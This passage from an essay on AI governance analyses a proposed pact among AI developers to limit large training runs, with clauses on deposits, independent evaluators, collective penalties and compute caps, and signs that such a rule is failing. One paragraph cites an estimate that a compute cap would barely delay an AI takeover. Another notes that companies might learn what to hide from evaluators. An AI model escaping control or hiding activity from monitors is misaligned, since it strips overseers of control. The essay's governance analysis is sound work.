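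6. If both teams confirm a forbidden run but can't identify its owner, every member loses its deposit unless its evaluators can account for all its chips. This is the last resort. Members do not go back to racing.
7. The rule takes effect when four developers have signed, and any developer that reaches a published threshold can join on the same terms. Members receive benefits, such as cheaper insurance or shared computing power, that they lose if they leave.
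8. Members review the compute limit every six months. The agreement expires after a year unless they renew it.

To reduce the antitrust risk, each developer could sign with the enforcement body instead of with its rivals. Each clause rests on an earlier result and on an assumption that may be false:

| Clause | Result that supports it | Assumption that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Breach** | Inspectors can confirm an undeclared run more easily than they can compare capability scores | Dangerous progress needs large runs |
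| **2. Evaluators** | Raising detection from 30% to 60% more than halves the deposit needed | Evaluators are independent and can see every site |
| **3. Confirmation** | Two investigations remove most of the cost of false alarms | The two teams don't share the same mistaken evidence |
| **4. Deposit** | A deposit takes as much from a leader as from a laggard | A secret run is unlikely to win the race outright |
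| **5. Advance payment** | In simulations, a punishment pool is stable because everyone can see who hasn't paid | The enforcement body values its future income more than a bribe |
| **6. Common penalty** | Collective penalties help most when outsiders can see a breach but not who committed it | Honest members can account for their chips |
| **7. Membership** | Benefits for members can hold together a coalition that would otherwise be small | Suppliers and governments don't offer outsiders the same benefits |
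| **8. Revision** | In Gan's model, the response window shrinks as compute grows | Progress between reviews is slow |

With embedded evaluators and two investigations, a deposit of 17.5 units is just enough to deter a gain of 6. A deposit of 25 still works if the evaluators detect only 42% of breaches instead of the expected 60%. Members that can't account for their chips lose the full deposit under clause 6, because a smaller penalty would give a developer a reason to hide its run at a shared data centre.

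The rule's most serious weakness is the assumption behind clause 4. If a secret run had a good chance of winning a large prize, a deposit of 25 units would be far too small to deter A. The rule would then depend on evaluators noticing the run and stopping it under clause 3.

Clause 7 is also hard to meet. A member that left would gain 6 units a quarter if the other four kept holding back. A developer that had just lost 25 units would therefore leave instead of paying again unless benefits were worth at least 8.5 units a quarter, before counting subscriptions and the cost of locking up the deposit. The developers probably can't create benefits that large without help from governments or chip suppliers.

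If small runs became the main danger, the developers could also limit the total computing power they use for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that companies shift computing power away from research on new capabilities. In its example, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%. A cap like this would cover post-training and many small experiments that a limit on individual runs would miss. But Larsen and Dean estimate that even a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by only about a year. They think that delay is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over.

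If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, members have to lower the limit by about two-fifths at each six-month review to keep the permitted capability constant. Pretraining loss, the measure behind OpenAI's perplexity proposal, could help them judge whether that reduction is enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in response to OpenAI's. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

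### Signs that a rule is failing

Members can notice some signs of failure without seeing inside a rival's data centre. Two examples are an alarm that nobody investigates and a confirmed breach after which the offender keeps its deposit. Alarms dismissed after investigation are less worrying, since the five monitors will raise about one false alarm a year even if everyone complies. A long period without alarms is more suspicious, because there is only about a 5% chance of going three years without one. The evaluators may have stopped looking, or the companies may have learned what to hide from them.

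Late declarations are another sign. A developer that declares one run a week late may have made a clerical error, but one that repeatedly declares runs only after evaluators ask about them may be declaring only what it expects them to find. The Accord's deadlines offer an early chance to watch for lateness. If a signatory still has no outside auditor on 1 January 2027, the response of the other companies and the White House will show how seriously they take the deadlines.

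Several developers may also give the same excuse in the same quarter. The excuse may be true if, for example, software they all use has a fault, which evaluators can check. Otherwise, the developers may have agreed on a story or found the same loophole. Exemptions need particular attention. Under Amodei's waiting period, for example, every company would have a reason to describe its capabilities research as safety work.

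A developer far behind the frontier may leave the agreement without adding much danger. A departure is more serious if the developer is near the frontier, has just set off an alarm or has recently bought far more computing power than its declared plans require. If other members then delay renewing the agreement, they may be preparing to leave too.

The enforcement body may have a good reason to waive a penalty once, but repeated waivers lead every member to expect more of them. Under the draft rule, the deposit no longer deters a breach if members expect the body to waive more than about 30% of confirmed forfeits. If the body published each waiver with the reason for it, members could see how close the waiver rate was to that threshold.
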